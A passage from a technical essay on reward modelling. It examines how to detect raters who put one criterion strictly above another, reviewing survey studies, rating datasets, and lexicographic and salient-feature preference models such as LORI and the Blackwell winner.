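A model trained with Nash learning still follows the majority of raters. Without a KL penalty, it always gives the more accurate of two answers if 51% of raters put accuracy first, just as it would if 99% did. If 51% put style first, it always gives the better-written answer, regardless of its errors.

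## Questions that reveal whether a rater trades off

A rater who always picks the more accurate answer when accuracy and style conflict may rank accuracy strictly first, or may be willing to trade but never have seen a pair where the gain in style was large enough to make up for the lost accuracy. The labels are the same in both cases, so a developer can't distinguish them by fitting separate rewards to groups of raters or by training a preference model on pairs. To find out, the developer has to ask raters different questions.

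### A priority, or too small an offer

Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, studied this ambiguity in three Norwegian travel surveys from 2002 and 2003. Respondents saw sets of six or nine pairs of trips and chose one trip from each pair. Among commuters and public transport passengers, between 21% and 33% in each set always chose the trip that was best on one criterion. Among car drivers in the town of Tønsberg, 41% did, and nearly all of them chose by the parking fee.

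The trips usually varied by 25% either way from the respondent's normal journey. For someone who normally pays €2.00 for a 30-minute trip, the smallest time saving on offer is 7.5 minutes and the largest price difference is €1.00. Leaving other criteria aside, if they value an hour at more than €8, they will always choose the faster trip, even though they do trade time against money.

Killi and colleagues compared respondents' choices with their answers to direct questions about the criteria. Before choosing, respondents said how much the difference between the best and worst level of each criterion would matter to them. In the survey of car commuters, 77% of the single-criterion answers came from people who had called the difference on that criterion "very important", compared with 42% among those who traded. After the third set, respondents said how many criteria had been decisive. Of the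 commuters who followed one criterion, 36% said only one had been decisive, compared with 12% of the others. The corresponding figures were 32% and 16% among public transport passengers in Tønsberg, and 10% and 6.5% in Oslo, but both differences were only weakly significant.

Killi and colleagues concluded that most of these people had strong preferences and were offered too narrow a range of options, though they could not rule out shortcuts. Their evidence is stronger against shortcuts than against strict priorities, because someone who puts travel time strictly first would also call the difference very important and name time as the decisive criterion.

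Two other results favour trade-offs. People with higher incomes were more likely to always choose the fastest trip, as expected if they were weighing time against money. Someone who ranks travel time above everything else should also always choose the fastest trip in all three sets, but only 8.3% of the commuters did, compared with 17% to 22% in any one set.

In the third set for commuters, the time range shrank from 25% to 10% either way. Among those who always took the fastest trip, the share who called the time difference very important fell from about 87% to 66%. The smaller time differences did not test whether these commuters would trade, because the price range shrank as well. In the €2.00 example, someone who values time at more than €8 an hour would still always take the faster trip.

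Rouwendal and Blaeij (2004), in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, compared such patterns with the predictions of a logit model, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, a rater who trades off criteria will still sometimes follow one criterion throughout. For example, a rater who picks the more accurate answer with 90% probability in each of nine pairs where the criteria conflict will pick it in all nine 39% of the time. If shown the same pair twice, this rater will give different answers 18% of the time. Rouwendal and Blaeij found far more single-criterion patterns and far fewer contradictions than the model predicted.

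That excess could also arise from differences between people who all make trade-offs. Suppose half the raters choose the more accurate answer 99% of the time and half choose it 50% of the time, and all of them would trade if the offer were large enough. A model that treats them as identical would use the average, 74.5%, and predict that 7% follow accuracy in all nine pairs and that 38% of repeated answers differ. The true figures would be 46% and 26%. Rouwendal and Blaeij observed departures from the model in the same directions, so they added differences between respondents to their model, along with groups of lexicographic respondents and an effect of remembering earlier choices.

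### Estimating how many raters do not trade

Researchers often exclude respondents who seem not to make trade-offs, and sometimes this changes the results little. *Preferences, rational choices and economic valuation*, a study of forest recreation, found no significant difference in willingness to pay between the full sample and sub-samples of "irrational" respondents. But in the transport surveys that Hess and colleagues analysed, excluding such respondents changed some estimates a great deal.

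A mixture model keeps everyone and estimates how common each decision rule is:

P(choice) = sum over rules d of P(d) · P(choice given rule d)

Kazagli and de Lapparent (2023) fitted such a model to Swiss travellers' choices between means of transport in *A discrete choice modeling framework of heterogenous decision rules*. Non-traders are again people who always choose the same option. The model has three groups: ordinary traders, traders who strongly favour one means of transport, and people who choose their favourite with probability 1. The larger the favourite's advantage over the alternatives, the more likely the model is to class a person as a trader with a strong favourite, who still counts towards the estimated value of time.

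A similar model for raters could include ordinary traders, traders with a very high exchange rate and raters with a strict priority rule, but it would need suitable pairs to tell them apart. Suppose a strict-priority rater mistakenly picks the less accurate answer 2% of the time, while a trader picks the more accurate answer in 90% of ordinary conflict pairs. If the two types are equally common, a rater who picks the more accurate answer in nine out of nine ordinary conflict pairs is only 68% likely to have a strict priority. A single pair is more informative if the less accurate answer has so much better style that the trader would pick it 90% of the time. A rater who still picks the more accurate answer is 91% likely to have a strict priority, based on that pair alone.

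The estimated shares can also change considerably depending on which rules the researcher includes in the model. For example, a mixture without a group for raters who trade off at high exchange rates would count many of them as strict-priority raters.

### A test with growing offers

Health economists have tried asking again with a better offer. Cairns, van der Pol and Lloyd (2002), in *Decision making heuristics and the elicitation of preferences*, noted that people may fail to trade because the range of offers doesn't capture their preferences. In a later experiment, Cairns and van der Pol (2004), in *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, varied the trade-offs systematically in response to each person's previous answer. For raters of model answers, the test could go as follows:

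1. Choose two criteria that somebody other than the rater can measure, such as accuracy checked by an expert and style graded by an editor.
2. Make pairs in which one answer is slightly less accurate but better written. Keep the accuracy loss fixed and raise the style lead until the rater switches to the less accurate answer or the style scale runs out.
3. Do the same with smaller accuracy losses, including near-ties and exact ties.
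4. Use several pairs for each combination of gaps, repeat some of them later, and scatter them among ordinary comparisons.

Suppose accuracy and style are each scored on a ten-point scale, and the less accurate answer leads on style by 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. The table gives the smallest lead at which each of four raters who make no mistakes would choose the less accurate answer.

| Accuracy loss | Accepts 3 style points per accuracy point | Accepts 12 style points per accuracy point | Ignores accuracy gaps up to 0.5 | Strict priority |
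|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | Never | Never | Never |
| 0.4 | 2 | 8 | 1 | Never |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Never |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the accuracy loss is 1.0, three of the four raters never switch, so a developer who tested only that loss might mistake all three for strict-priority raters. The rater with the high exchange rate would need a style lead of 12 points, which is more than the scale allows. Testing smaller losses can bring the required lead within the scale, because halving the loss halves the lead this rater needs. The rater with a threshold switches for any style lead when the loss is below 0.5 and for none when it is above.

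Pairs of equally accurate answers test whether the rater cares about style at all. A rater who chooses between them at random is ignoring style, so their refusal to trade accuracy for style isn't evidence that they rank accuracy above it.

No finite test can establish a strict priority. If a rater refuses to give up 0.2 points of accuracy for 8 points of style, that shows only that they value a point of accuracy more than 40 points of style. This bound may be all a developer needs, since a reward that weights accuracy more than 40 times as heavily as style will rank every pair within the tested range correctly.

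When the accuracy gap between two answers is too small for the rater to notice, even a strict-priority rater will choose by style. The choices alone don't show whether the rater missed the gap or deliberately ignored it. Good writing may also make an answer seem more accurate than it is, so the rater switches to it without knowingly giving up any accuracy. To distinguish these cases, the developer has to ask which answer the rater thinks is more accurate.

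Rater errors make the switching point harder to locate. A strict-priority rater with a 10% error rate will choose the less accurate answer in at least two of three equivalent pairs only 3% of the time. But a trader who follows the Bradley–Terry model, with weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for style, accepts the largest offer in the top row only 73% of the time, so the majority choice across three pairs would miss the switch 18% of the time. It is safer to check how often the rater chooses the less accurate answer as its style lead grows. That rate rises for a trader and stays level for a strict-priority rater.

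Raters who see the same pair twice may remember their first answer, which may make them look more reliable than they are. New pairs with the same gaps on each criterion avoid this problem, but they still don't show whether a rater refuses to trade off out of conviction, because of an instruction or as a shortcut.

The test supplies conflict pairs in which one answer has a large lead in style. Ordinary datasets lack such pairs, and fitted rewards can get them wrong. The evidence that larger offers change people's answers comes from choice experiments. Killi and colleagues cite Cairns and van der Pol and three other studies as evidence that more people may trade when researchers increase the compensation. How many raters of model answers would do the same is an open question.

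### A verdict on each criterion

Developers can also ask raters which answer is more accurate and which is better written, with ties allowed, before asking for an overall choice. This shows which pairs each rater sees as conflicts and which as ties on accuracy. Developers can then check how often style decides when accuracy is tied, which a fitted weight may understate if such ties are rare. But these judgments show only which answer is better on each criterion, not by how much, so they cannot replace the growing offers.

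*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) uses such verdicts to choose a policy. Its example is a self-driving car with one policy designed for comfort and another for speed. Overall, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy to the fast one. Yet a majority prefers switching between the two at random over using either one alone, because switching does acceptably on both criteria. No one could have predicted this from overall votes between the two original policies.

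The method uses the share of people who prefer one policy to another on each criterion. The developer specifies a target set of acceptable combinations of shares, such as all those with at least 40% on comfort and at least 40% on speed. For each candidate policy, the method finds the rival against which the candidate's shares fall furthest outside the target set. The best policy is the one for which this distance is smallest, and Bhatia and colleagues call it the Blackwell winner.

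"Preference Learning Along Multiple Criteria" proves that a suitable target set can reproduce the result of any weighted sum of the vote shares, while some target sets lead to a policy that no weighted sum can single out. In a user study with a simulated car, participants preferred the policy chosen with a target set, called the Blackwell winner, overall to the policy chosen from overall votes alone, the kind Nash learning looks for.

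A developer can therefore combine criteria without taking an exchange rate from the data, but has to be careful when the target cannot be met. Suppose everyone finds answer A more accurate and answer B better written, and the target is at least half the votes on each criterion. No policy can achieve this against every rival. The closest policy gives A half the time and B, the less accurate answer, the other half. If accuracy should come first, the developer must build that into the target set or into how the method measures shortfalls. The driving study shows that verdicts on separate criteria can lead to policies people like better, but it did not test whether those policies preserve a strict priority.

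### Ratings beside preferences

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each of two language-model answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotators then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid, but they could not call a tie.

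When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The five-point scale may be too coarse to record a difference they noticed, or a lower-ranked criterion may have decided between equally helpful answers. Helpfulness is close to an overall verdict, so a developer can't identify that criterion from this figure alone, but the correctness and coherence ratings could help.

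Developers can also use such ratings to check a fitted reward on each type of pair, which requires a measure of each criterion. The ratings may have the same biases as the choices, because the same person makes both.

Wang and colleagues also discarded some of the most relevant data, the 22% of pairs in which the annotators' average preference rounded to zero, because these might add noise to training. Some of those annotators may have been careless, but others may have ranked the criteria differently or agreed that the answers were nearly tied on what mattered most.

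Wang and colleagues then used the strength of preference, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", in two variants of the Bradley–Terry loss:

margin loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The margin loss trains the model to give the chosen answer a larger lead when the rater's preference is stronger. The scaled loss is equivalent to repeating each pair m times in the data, where m is the strength of the preference. On RewardBench, a test of how often reward models pick the better of two answers, the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. A model trained only to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and training that model further with the scaled loss raised the score to 93.7.

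These scores don't show whether the exchange rate between criteria improved. For a priority rater, the scaled loss changes that rate without making it more meaningful. In the earlier example where half the pairs tie on accuracy, suppose the rater marks "much better" whenever accuracy decides and "slightly better" whenever style does. The scaled loss then counts each accuracy pair three times, and the fitted exchange rate rises from 2.0 to 2.9.

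### Strength, ties and repeated judgments

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some evidence on whether raters' stated strength of preference is reliable. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

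| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If every participant had a fixed preference in each pair and slipped at random, a 68.0% agreement rate would mean that one judgment in five was a slip. The same calculation gives slip rates of 15% for "much better" and 29% for "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few pairs it could easily be due to chance. A change from "slightly better" to "about the same" also appears to count as a disagreement, so the true rate of reversals may be lower.

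A standard reward model treats consistent choices as strong preferences. Repeated judgments address this by giving the developer a separate estimate of how often raters err. The study had only ten people, too few to estimate this error rate for each criterion, and it didn't examine whether any of them used a priority rule.

The researchers trained and tested their reward model on only the "much better" pairs because the slight preferences were inconsistent. This may be reasonable for general quality, but it can hide a priority rater's lower-ranked criteria. If the rater uses style only to break ties in accuracy, many of the slight preferences will be based on style. Without those pairs, the fitted style weight falls, as it does when accuracy ties are rare.

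A rater who is offered a tie button may press it as soon as the main criterion is tied, without going on to the next. Wang and colleagues left the button out, partly to make annotators look more closely at small differences. A developer can record ties and still encourage that closer look by allowing ties on each criterion but requiring an overall choice. The accuracy gaps at which a rater starts to mark "tie" then show roughly where the threshold lies.

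Fitting a model to ties is harder. In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared text, images and other outputs on one stated criterion at a time. The paper's best reward model predicted the verdict in 73.7% of pairs without ties and 65.4% with them included. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a random guess is right half the time with two possible verdicts and a third of the time with three.

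### Rubrics that put hard rules before principles

Raters can also be models, and a developer can write a priority order into their instructions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, trained a language model to compare two answers in four steps:

1. List up to six differences between the answers and mark each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting are normally immaterial.
2. Turn the material differences into two to five hard rules that anyone could check, and add up to two principles for more subjective matters.
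3. Give a verdict on each rule and principle, with ties allowed.
4. Weigh the verdicts and choose an answer. The principles decide only if every hard rule is tied.

Hard rules therefore have priority over principles, but the model can still trade one hard rule against another. The instructions tell it to give more weight to a rule that one answer fails badly than to one it narrowly fails. Each rule also has a priority from 1 to 6, with factual accuracy at the top, but the model doesn't have to decide by the highest-ranked rule, so an answer with a small factual error can still beat one that ignores half the question.

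This procedure keeps subjective preferences from outweighing a hard rule, as they could in a weighted sum. Because it compares the two answers directly, it can also treat small differences as ties, but doing so could produce preference cycles.

RM-Bench, a test for detecting reward models that score polish above substance, comes closest to testing conflict pairs. The larger RIGHTDIFF model scored 76.1 on RM-Bench, while the best competitor Chen and colleagues tested scored 74.4. On RewardBench, the same RIGHTDIFF model scored 86.1, below the 90.4 of the best model that gives each answer a single score.

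Chen and colleagues also checked the model's reasons. When they rewarded it only for picking the right answer, 21.6% of its verdicts were correct but rested on differences that didn't match the reference reasons. When they also rewarded it for finding the differences in those reasons, that share fell to 5.1%. Another language model wrote the reference reasons, so the result doesn't show that either version decided as human raters do.

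None of these experiments tests the effect of putting hard rules before principles, because Chen and colleagues varied the training reward but kept the order of the steps the same. They also dropped training examples in which the procedure's result contradicted the original label. Those examples were the most likely to show where human raters had let a subjective advantage outweigh a hard rule.

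## Models that learn the rater's priority order or decision rule

An ordinary reward model fits a trade-off between criteria to any set of choices, even when the raters never let better style make up for a loss on a criterion they ranked higher. To capture how these raters decide, a developer needs a model that learns the decision rule along with the scores. Researchers have tried the models below on medical choices, legislative districts, shoes and simulated aircraft, but not on judgments of language-model answers.

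### Learning an order over known criteria

Learning a rater's priority order is easiest when the developer knows the criteria, each criterion has only a few levels, and only the order is unknown. Suppose a rater judges answers by accuracy, safety and brevity, follows a strict priority rule and never makes a mistake. In one pair, the rater picks the safer answer over the more accurate one. In another, where safety is tied, the rater picks the more accurate answer over the shorter one. A criterion can come first only if the rater never chose against it. The first pair rules out accuracy and the second rules out brevity, so safety comes first. The developer then sets aside the pairs that safety decides and repeats the search on the rest, which puts accuracy second and brevity last.

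Real raters make mistakes, so each criterion may conflict with some of their choices. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, look for the order that decides the most pairs correctly. Ten criteria have 3,628,800 possible orders, but the number of pairs a criterion decides correctly depends only on which criteria rank above it, not on their order. Dynamic programming can therefore build the best order from the best orders of smaller sets, and ten criteria have only 1,024 subsets.

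Moussa and Liu use dynamic programming to find the exact optimal order. They also approximate it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines the better orders it has found. In their tests, the genetic algorithm came very close to the optimum and predicted new preferences better than a greedy search that adds one criterion at a time.

A fixed order may be too rigid. A rater might care most about accuracy when both answers are safe, but most about brevity when both are unsafe, because a shorter unsafe answer does less harm. Lexicographic preference trees allow for this. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) defines them as trees in which each branching point has one criterion and a ranking of its levels, and each level leads to a branch with its own next criterion. Reading the ends of the branches from left to right gives the full ranking. *The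 complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) also allows one branching point to rank combinations of several criteria. Such a tree could put safety strictly first and still let accuracy and style trade off among equally safe answers.

A tree with a finite number of branches gives a ranking without cycles, so a single score can represent it. These methods recover the priority order itself, which a developer can read and check, but somebody has to name and grade the criteria first. When a rater chooses between two essays, the developer has no list of the criteria behind the choice.

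### LORI: several rewards in order

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, by Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, proposes a method called LORI that learns the criteria as well as their order. Instead of one reward it fits several, r₁, r₂ and so on, and compares two options on the first reward before moving to the next. Each reward has a threshold ε, which sets how large a lead has to be to count, and a consistency α, which sets how reliably the rater notices it. For reward i,

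P(A better on i) = σ(αᵢ · (rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ))

P(B better on i) = σ(αᵢ · (rᵢ(B) − rᵢ(A) − εᵢ))

P(tie on i) = 1 − P(A better on i) − P(B better on i)

A lead of exactly ε counts as a real difference half the time. The rater prefers A if A is better on the first reward, or if the first is tied and A is better on the second, and so on:

P(A preferred to B) = P(A better on 1) + P(tie on 1) · P(A better on 2) + P(tie on 1) · P(tie on 2) · P(A better on 3) + …

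In the example of the two answers about vaccines, suppose accuracy is the first reward and style the second, both with a threshold of 0.5 and a consistency of 4. Answer A leads on accuracy by 0.2 and answer B leads on style by 5. The model then gives a 23% probability that A is clearly more accurate, 6% that B is, and 71% that they tie. B wins nearly every tie because of its style, so it wins 77% of the time overall. If A's accuracy lead grows to 1.0, the three probabilities become 88%, 0.2% and 12%, and A wins 88% of the time.

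In the second case, B can win at most 12% of the time, however well written it is, because style matters only when the two tie on accuracy. A large enough style lead decides every tie but never overturns a clear lead on accuracy, and no increasing function of style in an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce this pattern.

With one reward and a threshold of zero, LORI becomes the Bradley–Terry model. If the first of several rewards has a threshold of zero, the probabilities that A is better and that B is better add up to 1, so ties never occur and the lower rewards have no effect. LORI therefore reaches an error-free strict priority rule only in the limit, as the threshold shrinks towards zero and the consistency grows even faster.

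LORI can represent preference cycles. Hüyük and colleagues give an example with three options whose rewards are X (−0.6, 2), Y (0, 0) and Z (0.6, −2), with every α and ε equal to 1. They write that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with a probability above 50%. But their formula gives X about a 48% chance of beating Y, and Y about a 42% chance of beating X. In the remaining 10% of cases, both rewards tie and neither option wins. Splitting those ties evenly gives X 53% against Y, Y 53% against Z and Z 56% against X, so the cycle holds, but only with this extra step.

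### How LORI finds the order

The fitting program starts with a first reward and a second reward, each with adjustable parameters. It changes all the parameters at once to make the observed choices as probable as possible, without trying out different priority orders. If raters decide by accuracy first, the fit improves when the first reward depends on accuracy. The program adjusts the thresholds in the same way.

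The developer still has to choose how many rewards to model. Hüyük and colleagues argue that a few are enough, because a low-ranked criterion matters only when all those above it tie. They simulated a rater with ten ordered rewards and fitted models with one to ten rewards to 10,000 choices. Prediction error fell sharply with the second and third rewards, then more slowly, and stopped falling after the seventh. The lowest three rewards affected the choices less than the noise did. The choices can therefore contain too little evidence for a model to learn a low-ranked criterion, even when the rater uses it.

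Priorities can also depend on the case. In another simulation, the priority order of a treatment's effectiveness and its side effects switched around a patient age of 40. LORI estimated the age and sharpness of the switch from the choices, but it had to estimate only those two numbers because the model already contained the right formula for the switch. A developer who did not suspect that age mattered would have had no reason to include that formula.

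### A simulated cancer treatment

The main experiment used a simulated cancer patient who was either treated or not at each of 20 steps. Treatment shrank the tumour but lowered the white blood cell count. The simulated clinicians' first priority was an average cell count of at least five. Among courses of treatment that met this target, they preferred the one with the smallest average tumour. Half of their treatment decisions were random, which left room for improvement.

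Hüyük and colleagues generated 1,000 courses of treatment and labelled 1,000 pairs of them. They compared LORI, which they fitted with two rewards, to T-REX, an existing method that learns one reward. On 1,000 new pairs, LORI predicted the preferred course with 92.4% accuracy and T-REX with 89.1%. The error bars over five repetitions were 2.7 points for LORI and 0.6 for T-REX.

This result shows that LORI can recover a priority order when one exists. The simulation generated its labels from two ordered rewards using LORI's own formula, and LORI was given the correct number of rewards. LORI's rewards could also level off at a learned maximum, as the true reward for the cell count did at five, while the single-reward model had to use a plain weighted sum. Some of the 3.3-point gain may therefore come from that ceiling rather than from the order.

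Treatment policies were then trained on the fitted rewards. The table shows how often the simulated expert would prefer a course of treatment from the first policy to one from the second.

| Comparison | First policy preferred |
|---|---|
| LORI against the clinicians | 71.5% ± 3.8 |
| One reward against the clinicians | 65.7% ± 1.2 |
| True rewards against the clinicians | 75.1% ± 1.3 |
| LORI against one reward | 68.9% ± 15 |
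| True rewards against LORI | 62.0% ± 16 |
| True rewards against one reward | 82.4% ± 0.5 |

LORI's policy did better on average, but the results varied widely between repetitions. The direct comparison with the single reward has an error bar of 15 points, which puts the result little more than one error bar from 50%. The comparison with the true rewards is just as uncertain, so it is hard to say how close LORI came to the best possible policy.

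In a control experiment, the expert traded off the two criteria using a single weighted sum: 0.8 times the cell count minus 0.2 times the tumour volume. LORI still fitted two ordered rewards and predicted 96.9% of choices correctly, compared with 97.0% for the single reward. Allowing for a priority that didn't exist barely reduced accuracy in this case, which is encouraging for developers who don't know whether their raters trade off. But the experiment involved only two quantities, both already measured, and a reward fitted to text would have far more freedom to fit a priority order to noise.

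### Liver transplants in the United States

The second experiment used real decisions about who received donated livers. Hüyük and colleagues treated each allocation as a preference for the recipient over everyone else on the waiting list. From 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers in 2019, they obtained 2,450,718 preferences. That number overstates the amount of evidence, since each decision produced about 620 preferences.

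Statistical survival models gave each patient two numbers. Need increases as the number of days the patient would survive without a transplant falls, and benefit is the number of extra days the transplant would add. Fitting one reward gave

r = 0.0086 · benefit + 0.0137 · need

so one day of need is worth 1.6 days of benefit. A patient who would die 65 days sooner without the liver would lose it to someone who stood to gain 104 more days from it. LORI instead gave

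r₁ = 0.0001 · benefit + 0.0139 · need

r₂ = 0.0562 · benefit + 0.0002 · need

with thresholds of 0.8944 and 1.8830. The first reward is almost entirely need and the second almost entirely benefit, although nothing in the method required them to separate this way. Dividing the first threshold by 0.0139 gives about 64 days of need. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that beyond a difference of about 65 days, no difference in benefit can outweigh need, and they write that this guarantees the liver to the needier patient.

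The fitted model does not guarantee this. At a difference of 65 days, the needier patient is clearly ahead in the model only 50% of the time, so a less needy patient with a much greater benefit would still get the liver in about half of such cases. At 130 days, that patient's chance is still up to 29%. It is more accurate to say that past about 65 days, extra benefit can hardly make the less needy patient the more likely choice.

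There is no correct answer to compare with this result, but it fits US liver allocation, which offers livers first to the sickest patients according to a medical score and then lets clinicians decline an offer. The priority order may therefore come from written policy rather than anyone's judgment about need and benefit. Hüyük and colleagues report no accuracy on held-out allocations, so the experiment cannot show whether LORI predicts these decisions better than a single reward function does.

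Neither experiment tested LORI's most ambitious feature, discovering criteria from scratch. In both, the rewards were simple functions of two measured quantities. With text, each reward would be a neural network, and the first might learn a blend of accuracy and style rather than a criterion a person would name.

### Simplifying each criterion before adding up

People may also simplify the facts before they compare them. In the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, some participants treated one dependent and two as the same. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) model this habit in two stages in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. The first stage edits the value of each criterion, using a separate function for each that is learned from people's choices. A function might turn 0, 1 and 2 dependents into 0, 1 and 1, or make each extra year of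 life count for less than the one before. The second stage combines the edited values by a fixed rule.

Cousins and colleagues derive the model from five axioms about the probability that a person chooses one option over another:

1. Complementarity: the order of presentation doesn't matter, so the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over A add up to 1.
2. Weak transitivity: the probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C, through a continuous function.
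3. Codomain span: for any option and any probability between 0 and 1, the option beats some other option with exactly that probability.
4. Noninteractive compositionality: the effects of changing two criteria separately determine the effect of changing both.
5. Conditionally interactive compositionality: the fourth axiom holds once certain context criteria are fixed, but those criteria can alter how the others count.

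The first three axioms together force the model

P(A preferred to B) = σ(h(A) − h(B))

where h is a single score and σ is an S-shaped curve, which may or may not be the logistic one. The fourth axiom makes h a sum of edited values, h₁ + h₂ + …, with one term per criterion. The fifth allows each term to depend on the context, so that life expectancy might count only for patients without dependents.

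This result is stronger than the axioms suggest, because weak transitivity alone permits preference cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, weak transitivity still holds because the first two probabilities determine the third. Whenever A beats B and B beats C at 80%, A has a 20% chance of beating C. Requiring every probability to occur rules out such cycles and leaves only models with a single score.

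A strict priority rule does not satisfy the axioms. If accuracy ranks first and a rater's reliability depends only on the deciding criterion, two equally accurate answers are equally likely to beat a less accurate third, even if one is better written. Those probabilities cannot determine the choice between the two, which breaks both weak transitivity and the Bradley–Terry condition. A rater who makes no mistakes also breaks the third axiom, because their choice probabilities are always 0%, 100% or, for exact ties, 50%.

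Cousins and colleagues list a priority rule as one possible second stage, which chooses the option by the most prominent criterion on which the edited values differ. But their theorem excludes this rule, and their fitted models add up the values instead. The sum can still rank options by strict priority when criteria have few levels and the weights fall steeply enough from one criterion to the next. Editing can sort values into fixed bands, but it cannot represent a threshold on the gap between two options.

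### Results on kidney allocation

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on two studies in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. After cleaning, the first study had about 383 choices from each of 15 people, and the second had 330 from each of 40. They also simulated five decision-makers with known rules, two of which went through the criteria one at a time. One of these two favoured patients with dependents, then those who would gain more years of life, then those who had waited longer. The models learned from 70% of each person's choices and predicted the rest.

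| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited values, then a sum | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley–Terry with a neural network | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The new model predicted real people's choices no better than a plain weighted sum, apart from a gain of one percentage point in the second study, which is well within the variation of about five points between people. It beat both the weighted sum and a neural network on all the simulated decision-makers except the one who counted how many criteria favoured each patient. An edited sum can therefore approximate a priority rule well enough to predict most choices of the two simulated decision-makers who went criterion by criterion, at least with a handful of coarse criteria.

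The case for the model on real people rests on its editing functions. In the functions fitted to one participant in the first study, having any dependents mattered much more than how many, past crimes hardly mattered, and extra life expectancy counted only for patients with no dependents. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices and the weighted sum predicted 76%, with error bars of four to five points. The fitted functions are plausible and match what other people said in interviews, but the two accuracies are too similar to confirm that the participant thought this way. Cousins and colleagues call for user studies to check whether people understand and trust such models.

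### Comparing only what stands out

LORI and the editing model both take some stable order or set of values as given. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, suppose instead that the criteria people look at change from pair to pair. When two options differ greatly in a few respects, people compare only those and ignore the rest. The model is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of wᵢ · (Aᵢ − Bᵢ), over the selected criteria i)

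with one weight w for each criterion. A fixed rule selects the t criteria on which the two options differ most. If t equals the number of criteria, the formula is the ordinary weighted sum with a Bradley–Terry choice rule.

The selection depends on the size of the gap, not the importance of the criterion. If t = 1 and the vaccine answers differ by 5 on style and 0.2 on accuracy, only style stays in the comparison, even for a rater who cares far more about accuracy. The units also matter, because a criterion scored from 0 to 100 will usually show larger gaps than one scored from 0 to 10.

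Selection, like a threshold rule, can create preference cycles. Suppose accuracy, safety and style have equal weights, and in that order X scores (4, 1, 0), Y scores (0, 4, 3) and Z scores (3, 0, 6).

| Pair | Gaps (accuracy, safety, style) | Largest gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 4, −3, −3 | Accuracy | X |
| Y and Z | −3, 4, −3 | Safety | Y |
| Z and X | −1, −1, 6 | Style | Z |

Bower and Balzano assume that a person who could consider everything at once would use all the criteria, and they treat the resulting ranking, not this cycle, as the rater's true preference. Here the totals are 5 for X, 7 for Y and 9 for Z, so the ranking is Z, Y, X, and two of the three choices contradict it. They aim to recover this ranking from the distorted choices.

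The model is easy to fit because the developer specifies the selection rule in advance. The program sets the ignored gaps to zero and runs an ordinary logistic regression on the rest. If a criterion never has one of the largest gaps in any pair, its weight can't be estimated from the data, and if it rarely does, estimating the weight takes many more comparisons. With one criterion selected per pair, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly with the square of the number of criteria, even when all criteria are selected equally often. In a simulation with ten criteria, an ordinary weighted sum fitted to choices of this kind did not improve with more data because it counted gaps that the simulated people had ignored.

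### Legislative districts and shoes

The best test of the idea on real data uses judgments about the shapes of American legislative districts, which Kaufman and colleagues collected in 2017. People picked the more compact of two districts in some tasks and ranked a larger set in others. Bower and Balzano fitted their model to 5,150 judgments of 94 pairs, using 27 measured features of each district. They then compared the ranking it implied with people's rankings of larger sets.

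The measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over seven test sets, tau was 0.35 for the new model, 0.21 for the weighted sum and 0.28 for a neural network that gave each district one score. The new model beat the weighted sum on six of the seven sets. The new model had one more setting, the number of selected features, which Bower and Balzano tuned on other rankings of larger sets, something a developer with only pairwise labels could not do.

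The judgments are hard to explain with a single Bradley–Terry score. In one set of three districts, people judged the first more compact than the second 100% of the time and the second more compact than the third 67% of the time, but they chose the first over the third only 70% of the time. Under any single score, the first should have beaten the third at least as often as it beat the second. Of 48 sets of three districts, 17 violated this requirement. None had a cycle of majority preferences, so the data are stronger evidence of uneven reliability than of cyclic preferences.

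The strongest evidence that pairwise choices distort judgments of compactness comes from 20 pairs of districts that appeared both in direct comparisons and in rankings of larger sets. In four of these pairs, the majority preferred one district in the direct comparison, but more people placed the other higher in the ranking. Twenty pairs is a small sample, and compactness has no agreed definition that could settle which answer was right.

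The new model did about as well as the weighted sum on a second dataset, in which participants looked at pictures of two shoes and said which was more open, pointed, sporty or comfortable. Both models predicted 73% to 80% of choices correctly for easy pairs and 56% to 60% for hard ones. Because each question named one attribute, participants may have had less reason to shift their attention between pairs.

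### Trees with a reward at each end

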